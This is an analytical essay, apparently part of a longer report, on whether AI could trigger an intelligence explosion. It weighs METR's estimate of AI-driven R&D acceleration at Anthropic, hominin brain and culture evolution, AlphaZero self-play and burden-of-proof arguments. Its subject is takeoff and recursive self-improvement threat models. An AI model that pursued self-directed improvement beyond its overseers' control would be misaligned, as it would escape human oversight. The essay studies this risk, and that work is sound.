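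In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

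METR's exact figure matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to Anthropic's decision in November that its newest model had not crossed it. The measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, or even to rule out 1.5.

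The larger dispute is over what caused the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to give them more compute for experiments too. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but research compute is a separate input. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. If both inputs grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55 percent of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent attributes about 44 percent of the acceleration to AI labour, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

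It is fair to say that AI still caused the rest at Anthropic, since the company would have had less use for the extra compute without it. But a software intelligence explosion has to work on a fixed stock of chips, and Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its recent progress therefore doesn't test whether such an explosion is possible.

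If METR is roughly right, a mild form of compressed progress has already happened at one company. A doubling of speed is much less than the tenfold speed-up MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined, and far from a takeoff within days. Whether it is the beginning of a sustained explosion depends on how the speed changes from here.

### Telling an explosion from a bigger budget

Ordinary growth in inputs can make AI progress faster, but progress should stop accelerating once spending and staff grow at a steady rate. In an early software explosion, progress would keep accelerating even if research compute stayed the same.

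| Evidence | Ordinary growth in inputs | Early software explosion | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | Straight line, steeper only if inputs grow faster | Line keeps getting steeper | Roughly straight since 2024, with the latest record at the upper edge |
| Speed of progress at one company | Rises, then levels off | Rises again in each period | About doubled at Anthropic, from a single comparison |
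| Efficiency gains with research compute fixed | Steady or slowing | Speeding up | Nobody has published this measurement |

METR compared two periods, which is enough to estimate how much progress sped up but not to show whether it is still speeding up. A single doubling can't show whether the acceleration will compound. If it does, Cotra notes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

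Whether the Epoch data show an acceleration depends on the dates chosen. The record rose by about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until November 2026, or 1.7 times as fast. But in October 2025 the record was about 2 points below the trend line. If the period is instead divided at December 2025 and ends in June 2026, both rates are about 15 points a year.

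A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Similarly, a record that passes from companies that improve slowly to one that improves faster can accelerate even if every company improves at a constant rate.

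Another year of data would help show whether progress is still accelerating. If the record rises from 174 at the old rate of 14 points a year, it will reach about 188 in November 2027. At the recent rate of 22 points a year, it will reach 196, and if the rate increases by the same factor again, it will reach about 211. Epoch's current prediction interval is almost 10 points wide, so 188 and 196 might be hard to tell apart, but 211 would be a clear sign of continuing acceleration. It would still not show that software alone was responsible unless the leading companies disclosed how much their research compute had grown.

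## Human evolution and cumulative culture as precedents

Defenders of an intelligence explosion also point to human evolution, because a few years of AI data can't show whether an acceleration will last. Over several million years, one lineage of African apes became able to split atoms and land on the Moon, while its closest living relatives, the chimpanzees, still use stones to crack nuts. If fairly small changes to a brain made this difference, small improvements to an AI system might have very large effects too. How far the comparison holds depends on how much of the human advantage comes from the brain rather than from what people learn from each other.

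### Four times the brain in seven million years

Hominins are the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, list the average volume inside their skulls, which is close to brain volume. The table gives some of these averages, with approximate dates. The average for modern chimpanzees is 405 millilitres.

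| Species | Years ago | Average volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 ml | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3 million | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.3–1.5 million | 609 ml | 6 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.6 million–100,000 | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000–300,000 | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000–40,000 | 1,415 ml | 25 |
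| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | before 12,000 | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | | 1,330 ml | more than 500 |

The growth in brain size was uneven. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined data from fourteen studies and found two periods of growth, from 2 to 1.5 million years ago and from 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. Brain size changed little between them, or in the million years before the first. Some species also kept small brains. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived in Indonesia about 100,000 years ago and made stone tools, had a brain of only 426 millilitres.

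Researchers disagree about what drove the growth in hominin brain size. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls and repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data because the dates, body weights and family relationships are uncertain. They found brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in the later ones. This fits a feedback loop in which larger brains made culture or language more useful, and these favoured larger brains. Tattersall and colleagues call the growth "extremely episodic and irregular". They think something outside hominin social life must have driven it, because brains grew independently in at least three lineages.

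### An enlarged primate brain?

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted the neurons in the brains of many mammals and concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the mass expected for its number of neurons, and the usual primate ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex to neurons elsewhere. The human brain stands out for its total number of neurons. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives about 86 billion for humans, 33 billion for gorillas and 28 billion for chimpanzees.

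A large number of neurons isn't enough by itself. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human's (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014). But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and fewer than 6 billion were in the cortex.

*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) rejects a related claim, that the human brain is only 10 percent heavier than expected for a primate of human body weight. That calculation ignored the resemblance between related species and included humans when estimating the trend they were compared against. With better methods, Miller and colleagues found that hominins had clearly departed from the primate relationship between brain and body size.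 This finding concerns the brain's size relative to the body, so it can be true alongside the finding about what the brain consists of. They also found that the neocortex, the outer layer often credited with human intelligence, is not exceptionally large compared with the rest of the brain.

The genetic changes behind this enlargement may have been small. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes most of it to changes in a few regulatory genes, which let the brain keep growing at the foetal rate after birth. There is also some evidence that the brain was reorganised. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old estimates that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30 percent of the neocortex in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees.

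If having three times as many neurons fully explained the difference between humans and chimpanzees, AI developers would already have made the equivalent change many times. Compute for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude since 2012, or about seventeen triplings, and this growth produced rapid but fairly smooth progress. Yudkowsky, however, thinks that most of the difference lies in better "algorithms", meaning the way the brain processes information, rather than in size.

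### Yudkowsky's argument, premise by premise

Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that better minds did not become steeply harder to build. The argument has six steps:

1. Natural selection worked in essentially the same way throughout the evolution of mammals, with no innovation as basic as the earlier appearance of sexual reproduction.
2. Later improvements did not take much longer than earlier ones. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*.
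3. The later improvements were not much smaller than the earlier ones, judging by tools, campfires, throat shapes suited to speech, and brain size.
4. The returns on improving hominin minds therefore did not fall steeply.
5. Engineers should not find the task harder than natural selection did, since they can plan ahead.
6. If the improved minds did the improving, progress would speed up, because natural selection never became cleverer as brains did.

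Engineers have large advantages over natural selection. They can design a freely rotating wheel, which evolution has produced only a few times because the intermediate forms are useless. Natural selection is also slow, since even a useful gene can take hundreds of generations to spread through a population. But evolution has had hundreds of millions of years, and even if a task is easier for engineers overall, their advantage may vary from stage to stage. Yudkowsky grants that engineers could gain most in the early stages, though he considers it unlikely.

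Brain size is separate evidence that extra thinking was valuable during human evolution. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been of little use, a mutation that let the brain do the same thinking with slightly less energy would have led to a smaller brain, leaving more energy for something else, such as the immune system. Instead, brains grew as they improved, so extra thinking must have been more useful than other uses of that energy. By the same reasoning, its value may have fallen since the Ice Age. In the figures from Tattersall and colleagues, the average brain today is 11 percent smaller than it was then, although people have become far more capable.

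### What the fossils can't measure

The second and third steps are hard to test because nobody has a unit in which to compare the two improvements. Selection for cleverness may also have been much stronger during the later improvement, if competition among hominins had come to depend much more on it. In that case, the improvement per unit of selection pressure could have fallen even though the time between species did not lengthen.

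Yudkowsky answers with a standard result from genetics. A mutation that raises its bearers' number of surviving offspring by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N) ÷ s generations, where N is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with s = 0.03 has a 6 percent chance and takes 875 generations, while one with s = 0.003 has a 0.6 percent chance and takes 8,750. So if the benefit of successive mutations had fallen steeply, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

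This shows that the reproductive benefits stayed high, but not that the gains in intelligence did. If cleverness mattered more and more for survival, smaller and smaller gains in it could have brought the same number of extra children. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen when everyone prefers the cleverest mate, but thinks that finding diminishing returns in the record takes a "baroque interpretation". The feedback loop that Püschel and colleagues suggest makes such an interpretation less far-fetched, because in it culture keeps raising the value of intelligence.

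Even if his reading is right, it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. He describes the returns on selection as linear or moderately better than linear, and says that linear returns could easily explain the record if selection pressure was rising. In Jones's equation, linear returns mean that r is exactly 1. If the improved minds then did the research, and their output rose in proportion to their intelligence, growth would be exponential, at a constant rate. The fossil evidence is far too coarse to distinguish an r of 0.8 from one of 1.2.

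Yudkowsky also argues that if returns had diminished, humans would have close competitors, much as many species have evolved poisons and none is far ahead of the rest. But humans lack close competitors today partly because those competitors died out. Several hominin species usually lived at the same time, as Tattersall and colleagues emphasise, and Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours.

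Another worry is that human intelligence was a fluke. People can ask about its origin only on a planet where it evolved, so the process may have been much less likely to succeed than it looks. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks. Some locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred. Among the few lockpickers who open all five in time, the harder locks will have taken no longer than the easier ones. By the same logic, very unlikely steps in evolution should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life. The change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* took only a few million years, which is too short for such a step. Brains also grew in several separate lineages, which makes a fluke less likely, at least for brain size.

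### A changed target

Christiano explains the sudden rise of humans without assuming anything unusual about the returns on intelligence. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a blog post that quotes and criticises his argument, calls it the "changing selection pressures argument". He argues that chimpanzees' survival depended very little on inventing technology or passing on knowledge, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both may have gone unused for millions of years. Natural selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain much less from teaching the next generation than their group does. Once circumstances made these skills worth having, they could improve very fast.

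AI developers already aim for useful abilities and would presumably adopt such simple changes as they found them. If Christiano is right, usefulness should rise much more smoothly in AI than it did in hominins. AI Impacts' histories of technology support the general principle, because large jumps were much more common in features that nobody was trying hard to improve.

Yudkowsky replies that human brains evolved to chip handaxes and outwit other people, yet they can also do nuclear physics. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a modest change to an ape's brain opened up a huge range of new tasks at once, so such changes must exist. That seems right, but it doesn't show that AI developers will come across one suddenly. Developers looking for general ability may find parts of it early and sell them, whereas natural selection didn't favor chimpanzees for being slightly better at physics.

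*Continuing the takeoffs debate* raises a more serious difficulty for Christiano's argument, that developers may overlook simple changes too. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after an influential critique by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Similarly, probably no one who had seen only chimpanzees would have predicted the enormous value of culture. A neglected idea might have a larger effect the later someone finds it, because more computing power would be available to exploit it. And developers can train only on what they can measure. If they reward success on tasks with checkable answers and hope that broader abilities follow, their methods may resemble evolution more than Christiano assumes.

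The post also discusses why chimpanzees never developed much culture. Culture may be of little use to animals that copy each other badly. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through an average of ten learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent it passes through twenty, and at 99 percent through a hundred. A smooth improvement in copying can therefore make culture abruptly more valuable, even if what evolution selects for stays the same. The post gives this kind of explanation a 40 percent chance of being the most important one. It gives 45 percent to Christiano's explanation, that evolution wasn't selecting for cultural skills, and 15 percent to the possibility that such skills were too complex for apes to evolve. These probabilities are guesses, and the biological record does little to settle which explanation is right.

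### The ratchet

Many researchers think that people surpass apes mainly because they build on what earlier generations learned. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares this to a ratchet, a wheel that can turn forwards but not slip back. One person improves a tool, others copy the improvement faithfully, and the next inventor starts from there. After enough generations, the tool is better than any individual could have made alone. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that in most places people live, they need inherited knowledge even to survive, such as how to make a kayak or remove the poison from a plant.

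In 2007 Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and physical causes, but much better on problems that required learning from others. This suggests that the children's main advantage was a talent for acquiring culture. The comparison is limited because all the testers were human, which may have helped the children, and because a two-year-old's brain is still developing.

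Stone tools show when knowledge began to accumulate. The oldest date from about 3.3 million years ago, according to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, and simple flakes struck from a core became common after about 2.9 million years ago. Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make tools from sites spanning those 3.3 million years. They compared these counts with other primates' tools and with stone-working experiments, and estimated that toolmakers could manage one to six steps without accumulated knowledge. Tools stayed within that range until about 1.8 million years ago. For the next 1.2 million years they took four to seven steps, only slightly more than before. After about 600,000 years ago, they took five to eighteen.

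Other evidence points to roughly the same period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the first cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people began to make stone-tipped spears and other tools with several parts. Modern volunteers find it extremely hard to learn how to fix a stone to a shaft just by watching. The second period of brain growth that Gingerich identified began at about the same time. This is consistent with a feedback loop between brain growth and culture but doesn't prove one.

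Hominins made tools for more than two million years before their knowledge clearly began to accumulate. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the dates of early African sites long enough to suggest that hominins had forgotten how to make tools. If they did pass this knowledge down without a break, that was not enough to make it accumulate. They also had to copy accurately enough to preserve improvements, and to keep making new ones.

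These data have weaknesses. Wood, hide and rope rarely survive, so cumulative culture may have begun earlier than the stone tools suggest. *Complexity and technological evolution*, which predates Paige and Perreault's study, argued that no existing dataset met the requirements for testing whether technology in general grows more complex. A count of steps also doesn't measure how useful a tool is.

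### How population size enters

If culture accumulates across many minds, the number of minds should matter. In a 2004 model, Henrich assumed that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of those. With N learners:

change in average skill = β × (ln N + 0.58) − α

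Here α is how far a typical learner falls short, and β is how much learners differ. A harder skill has a larger α, and it survives only if N is large enough to keep the total from falling below zero. That takes about 1,700 learners if α is 8 times β, and about 4,500 if α is 9 times β. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmania had simpler technology than mainland Australia.

Experiments support part of this account. Derex and colleagues had groups of different sizes learn to make a simple and a complex tool in a computer game, and larger groups were better at preserving the complex one. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that preserving a complex technology is different from making technology more complex over time.

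In the model, each generation's progress rises only with the logarithm of the population, so a thousand times as many AI researchers would add just 6.9 times β to it. But a program can copy another program exactly, and if this reduces α to zero, even a small group permanently keeps every improvement it makes.

### Pope's argument from the bottleneck

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that culture caused the human takeoff by removing a bottleneck that AI never had. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it learns disappears when it dies. Only its genes pass to the next generation, and they change very slowly.

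Pope roughly estimates how much this wastes. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, that is still more than 100,000 adjustments for each step of evolution. The estimate assumes that an adjustment in a brain is as valuable as a step of evolution. This is little more than a guess, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if the guess were considerably wrong. Once people could pass on what they had learned, progress was bound to accelerate enormously, even if their brains had barely improved.

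AI developers have no comparable store of discarded learning to recover. They don't train billions of systems, throw away everything those systems learned and keep only a slight change to the design. They usually train each new model from scratch, but reusing the computation from earlier models would gain little because each leading model uses much more than the last. If computation increases tenfold each time, for example, all earlier models together used about 11 percent as much as the newest one.

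If Pope is right, the speed of the human takeoff is little evidence about AI. This is a strong objection to using the gap between humans and chimpanzees to estimate what a slightly better AI system could do. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's narrower claim that better brains did not become steeply harder to evolve, because that claim is about biological improvement before most of the cultural takeoff. Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff from AI systems that do AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects a smaller relative jump than culture gave humans.

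One part of the argument may have weakened since 2023. AI companies now run large numbers of agents that work on a problem for hours, and much of what an agent works out is lost when the task ends unless someone saves it or uses it for training. This is a smaller version of the bottleneck Pope describes. But agents already leave code and notes behind, and developers train models on successful attempts, so any remaining gain is probably far smaller than 100,000-fold.

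### Has AI already taken the gain?

If culture explains most of human success, a single brilliant AI system may achieve less than its intelligence suggests. A genius born 100,000 years ago could not have built a computer, because computers depend on thousands of earlier discoveries. Likewise, an AI system that outperformed every human researcher would depend on knowledge that nobody had yet discovered, some of which would have to come from slow experiments.

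Because AI systems can be copied, they could share knowledge far better than people do. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may be only 1 percent of the way past the threshold at which minds can pool their knowledge. He also gives the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little may have brought most of the benefit. A thousand people who preserve 1 percent of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who preserve nothing, but perfect sharing might not bring a second leap of that size. The printing press is some evidence against this counterargument, because it came long after speech and writing and still seems to have had very large effects.

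Language models also learn from books, scientific papers and computer code that people produced over centuries, so they don't have to repeat humanity's progress from stone tools to science. Hominins gained access to culture suddenly, and the equivalent step for AI has therefore largely happened already.

Training on human writing, however, gives a model much of what people already knew, and it can gain each piece of knowledge this way only once. An explosion would require AI systems to produce new knowledge faster and faster. Easy copying helps by spreading each discovery at once, but the next discovery is just as hard to make and still needs compute to test.

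The table compares the two precedents with an AI system that does AI research.

| | Hominin brains | Cumulative culture | AI research loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What improves | The brain | Shared knowledge and tools | Software, and later chips |
| What does the improving | Natural selection | People | AI systems, at first with people |
| Do improvements speed up the next ones? | Perhaps, by raising the value of intelligence | Yes, through better tools and larger populations | Yes, if AI does much of the research |
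| Can the mind redesign itself? | No | No | Yes, at least in part |
| Time over which progress sped up | Millions of years | Hundreds of thousands of years | Unknown |

Evolution gave humans better brains, and culture let them use existing knowledge to produce more, but people did not use their discoveries to redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky takes this as a reason to expect AI to advance faster than human civilisation did, since people achieved so much with brains they could not upgrade. The inference is reasonable if AI's upgrades to itself are large and keep coming, but we can't learn from human history whether they would be, because people have never upgraded themselves in this way.

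## AlphaZero as a small-scale precedent

Some game-playing programs have improved much faster than human brains or culture did, by learning from their own games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and within three days could beat the program that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go. Because each improvement in play helped to produce the next, some defenders of the idea of an intelligence explosion treat these programs as a precedent.

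### How the programs learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network with a search. For each position, the network gives every possible move a probability and predicts who will win. The search explores possible continuations, starting with the moves the network rates most probable and using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. It returns most often to the moves that turn out well. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one.

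Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of only 10 percent, but the search looks ahead and spends 60 percent of its simulations on it. Training then shifts the network's figure from 10 towards 60. It also shifts the network's prediction of the winner towards the actual result. Apart from a term that keeps the network's parameters small, training minimises:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

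Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. π is the probability the search assigns to each move, and p is the probability the network assigns to it. In the next game, the search starts from better guesses and so finds better moves for the network to learn.

The loop depends on the network playing better with search than without it. The final version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

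The backgammon program TD-Gammon was already learning by self-play in the 1990s (*SPADE*, 2026). Two Go programs that preceded AlphaGo Zero also trained by self-play, but reached only a weak amateur level. AlphaGo Zero used a much deeper network and put the search inside the training loop.

### Three games, one method

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

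The table gives AlphaZero's 2018 results, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

| Game | Total training | First overtook | Match after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, after 2 hours | Won 91 percent of games against Elmo |
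| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Lee, after 30 hours | Won 61 percent of games against AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on rules people had refined for years. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a general method could also be strong. DeepMind still trained separate copies for chess, shogi and Go, so no single copy could play all three.

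The training times were short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to generate the games. A single TPU would have needed about five years for the chess games and almost 180 years for the Go games. AlphaGo Zero also learned from far more experience than people do. Its 4.9 million games would take someone playing five games a day about 2,700 years.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

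In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky treated AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of a long debate with Hanson about "foom", their term for an extremely fast takeoff. Hanson had put more weight on accumulated knowledge and specialised components than on a system's basic design, but AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and became stronger with a simpler design. Go programs had also gone from never beating a professional to far surpassing all of them in about two years. Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI.

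Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool that outperforms people at a particular task, and that computer science already had many of these, such as methods for sorting lists. He argued that most practical problems require complicated combinations of such tools, where the details matter more than the architecture. Hanson's question was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He thought success at one game with exact rules was little evidence about that.

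DeepMind's tests support Yudkowsky's view that architecture is important within Go. Changing the type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. The comparison with AlphaGo Master is less favourable to him. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games, and it was only 327 points weaker than AlphaGo Zero. Human knowledge was unnecessary, but discarding it helped much less than the better algorithm did.

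Later AI partly supports each of them. Language models with fairly simple designs now handle a very wide range of tasks, which Hanson's view made unlikely. He had estimated that, at past rates, human-level AI might take centuries, which now looks far too long. But much of language models' breadth comes from human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge he emphasised.

In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky extended the argument to a hypothetical "AGI Zero". If a program could surpass all human knowledge of Go by teaching itself, he saw no strong reason why another could not do the same for reasoning or scientific research. That depends on how such a program would find out whether it had reasoned well.

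### A jump in Go but not in chess

Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best professionals (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). In 1997, the leading program won two of three games against trainee professionals, but with a head start of 11 stones (computer-go.info, *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*). AlphaGo Zero covered the whole human range in a few days, using methods that researchers had developed over those decades.

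Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs had improved by an average of 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s. DeepMind's first published version of AlphaGo, from October 2015, was rated 3,144, and AlphaGo Zero was rated 2,041 points higher two years later. That gain equaled about 24 years of progress at the average rate, though the comparison is rough because the two sources calculated their ratings differently. The largest step, from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master, equaled about 13 years of progress, and the step from Master to AlphaGo Zero about four. Superhuman play was also less surprising to anyone who had followed the trend closely. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated it and predicted that programs would reach that level in about four years.

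More powerful hardware during play can't explain the jump. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times as much computing power was associated with about 246 more Elo points in Go. At that rate, a gain of 2,041 points would take roughly 200 million times as much computing power. But AlphaGo Zero played on four TPUs, while the 2015 version of AlphaGo had used 176 graphics processors.

Training is a better explanation. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex. He found that with ten times as much training compute, a program could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the compute during games. DeepMind used so much compute to train AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero that researchers who track AI's use of compute sometimes treat both as outliers. Part of the jump in Go performance therefore came from more training compute.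 The rest is hard to measure because earlier Go programs relied much less on training.

In chess, AlphaZero was barely ahead of the trend. Its score against Stockfish implies a lead of about 52 Elo points, less than a year and a half of progress at chess programs' average rate of 37.6 points a year, although the many draws between strong programs make the gap look smaller. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018 in the ratings of programs tested by a Swedish association. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years and was partly caused by new hardware. In shogi, where programs had only recently begun to beat human champions, AlphaZero's lead was about 400 points. Self-play brought a smaller advantage in chess, where people had already refined the older approach for decades.

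The method also became practical only once chips were fast enough. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke reports that a recent version of Stockfish can match Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 supercomputer, on an ordinary processor from 1994. Neural-network chess programs do less well on slow hardware.

### What the loop left out

AlphaZero got better at playing but not at learning. DeepMind's researchers chose the size of the network, the training method and the number of simulations per move, and AlphaZero's improvement at playing did not change any of these choices. AlphaGo Zero came closest to improving its own method between its two training runs, when the researchers used the first network to retune the search for the second run.

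AlphaZero's progress also slowed. In Andy Jones's experiments, every training run improved slowly at first, then rapidly, then plateaued. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) notes that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero likewise improved very little late in training. It suggests that much larger networks might have become stronger in the same time. If so, the method had not reached its limit, but people would have had to build a larger network to get further.

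Even before the plateau, the gains in Hex did not accelerate. Playing strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. On a fixed set of chips, a program that reached some level after one day would need until day 10 to gain another 500 points and until day 100 to gain 500 more. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a steady rise in Elo over time would mean exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Here the odds grow more slowly than that. Doubling the training time multiplies them by about 2.4, so each doubling of the odds takes longer than the one before.

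This slowdown is weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion, because AlphaZero's better play did not let its chips run more games. AlphaZero lacked the feedback that drives acceleration in the growth models, so its slowdown could not show whether that feedback would be strong enough to cause an explosion.

AlphaZero also had an advantage that most research lacks, because the rules of a game determine exactly which moves are legal, what position each move leads to and who has won. During its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second and received the correct result of every one. Testing a new training method in the largest AI models is far slower and more expensive.

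### Self-play in mathematics and code

Mathematics and programming share some of this advantage, since computers can check many of the answers. In 2025, a system called Absolute Zero used such checks to let a language model invent its own programming problems, attempt them and learn from the results. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such training depends on exact checks. One part of their system wrote short Python programs, and another predicted what each program would print. In some versions, a filter ran every program twice and discarded any that failed or gave different results.

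With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14 percent to between 67 and 71 percent, even when the system rewarded the model for agreeing with its own other answers rather than for being correct. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1 percent under every reward tested. When the reward was for agreement, the model soon learned to give the same wrong answer every time. When the reward was for correctness, the training data filled up with programs whose output was ambiguous, such as ones that printed items in an unpredictable order. Go doesn't need such a filter because its rules determine the result of every game.

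The training shares AlphaZero's limits too. People still choose the learning algorithm, and Pu and colleagues found that even stable training reached a ceiling when the model ran out of new kinds of problems to set itself. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that training can collapse when the problems look different but exercise the same skills. Its remedy, translating problems into code to compare them, may not work in fields that are hard to formalise. Unlike AlphaZero, these models start with what they have learned from text written by people, so their gains are not evidence that a system can do without human writing.

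Some AI research has the kind of feedback that made AlphaZero possible. A program can measure within seconds whether new code runs faster, and within minutes whether a small model learns better. AI could become superhuman at such tasks very quickly, perhaps within a single training run. AlphaZero shows that going from beginner to better than any human can take hours or days when feedback is exact and fast and there is enough compute to use it. It is not evidence that AI could improve as quickly at choosing a research direction or predicting what will work in the largest models, where even the best human researchers may wait months to learn whether they were right.

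## How much a lack of precedent should count

AlphaZero, human evolution and cultural history are only partial precedents, because nobody has yet seen a technology take over its own research and keep accelerating. Critics see this as a reason to presume that an intelligence explosion won't happen. How strong that presumption should be depends on which past cases we count, and on whether one could have happened in any of them.

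### The burden of proof

Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it is implausible before one considers the specific evidence for it, and he counts sustained explosive growth as such a claim. In his view, its defenders need to give many strong reasons for it, and showing that it is physically possible, or that nothing we know rules it out, is not enough. Until they provide those reasons, he thinks we should consider an explosion unlikely.

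Bayes' rule shows how heavy this burden is. It multiplies the prior odds of a claim by a factor to get the odds after seeing the evidence. The factor is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the prior probability of the claim is 10 percent, a factor of 9 brings it to even odds. If the prior is 1 percent, the factor has to be 99, and if it is 0.1 percent, 999. Two people who agree about all the evidence can therefore reach very different conclusions if their priors differ.

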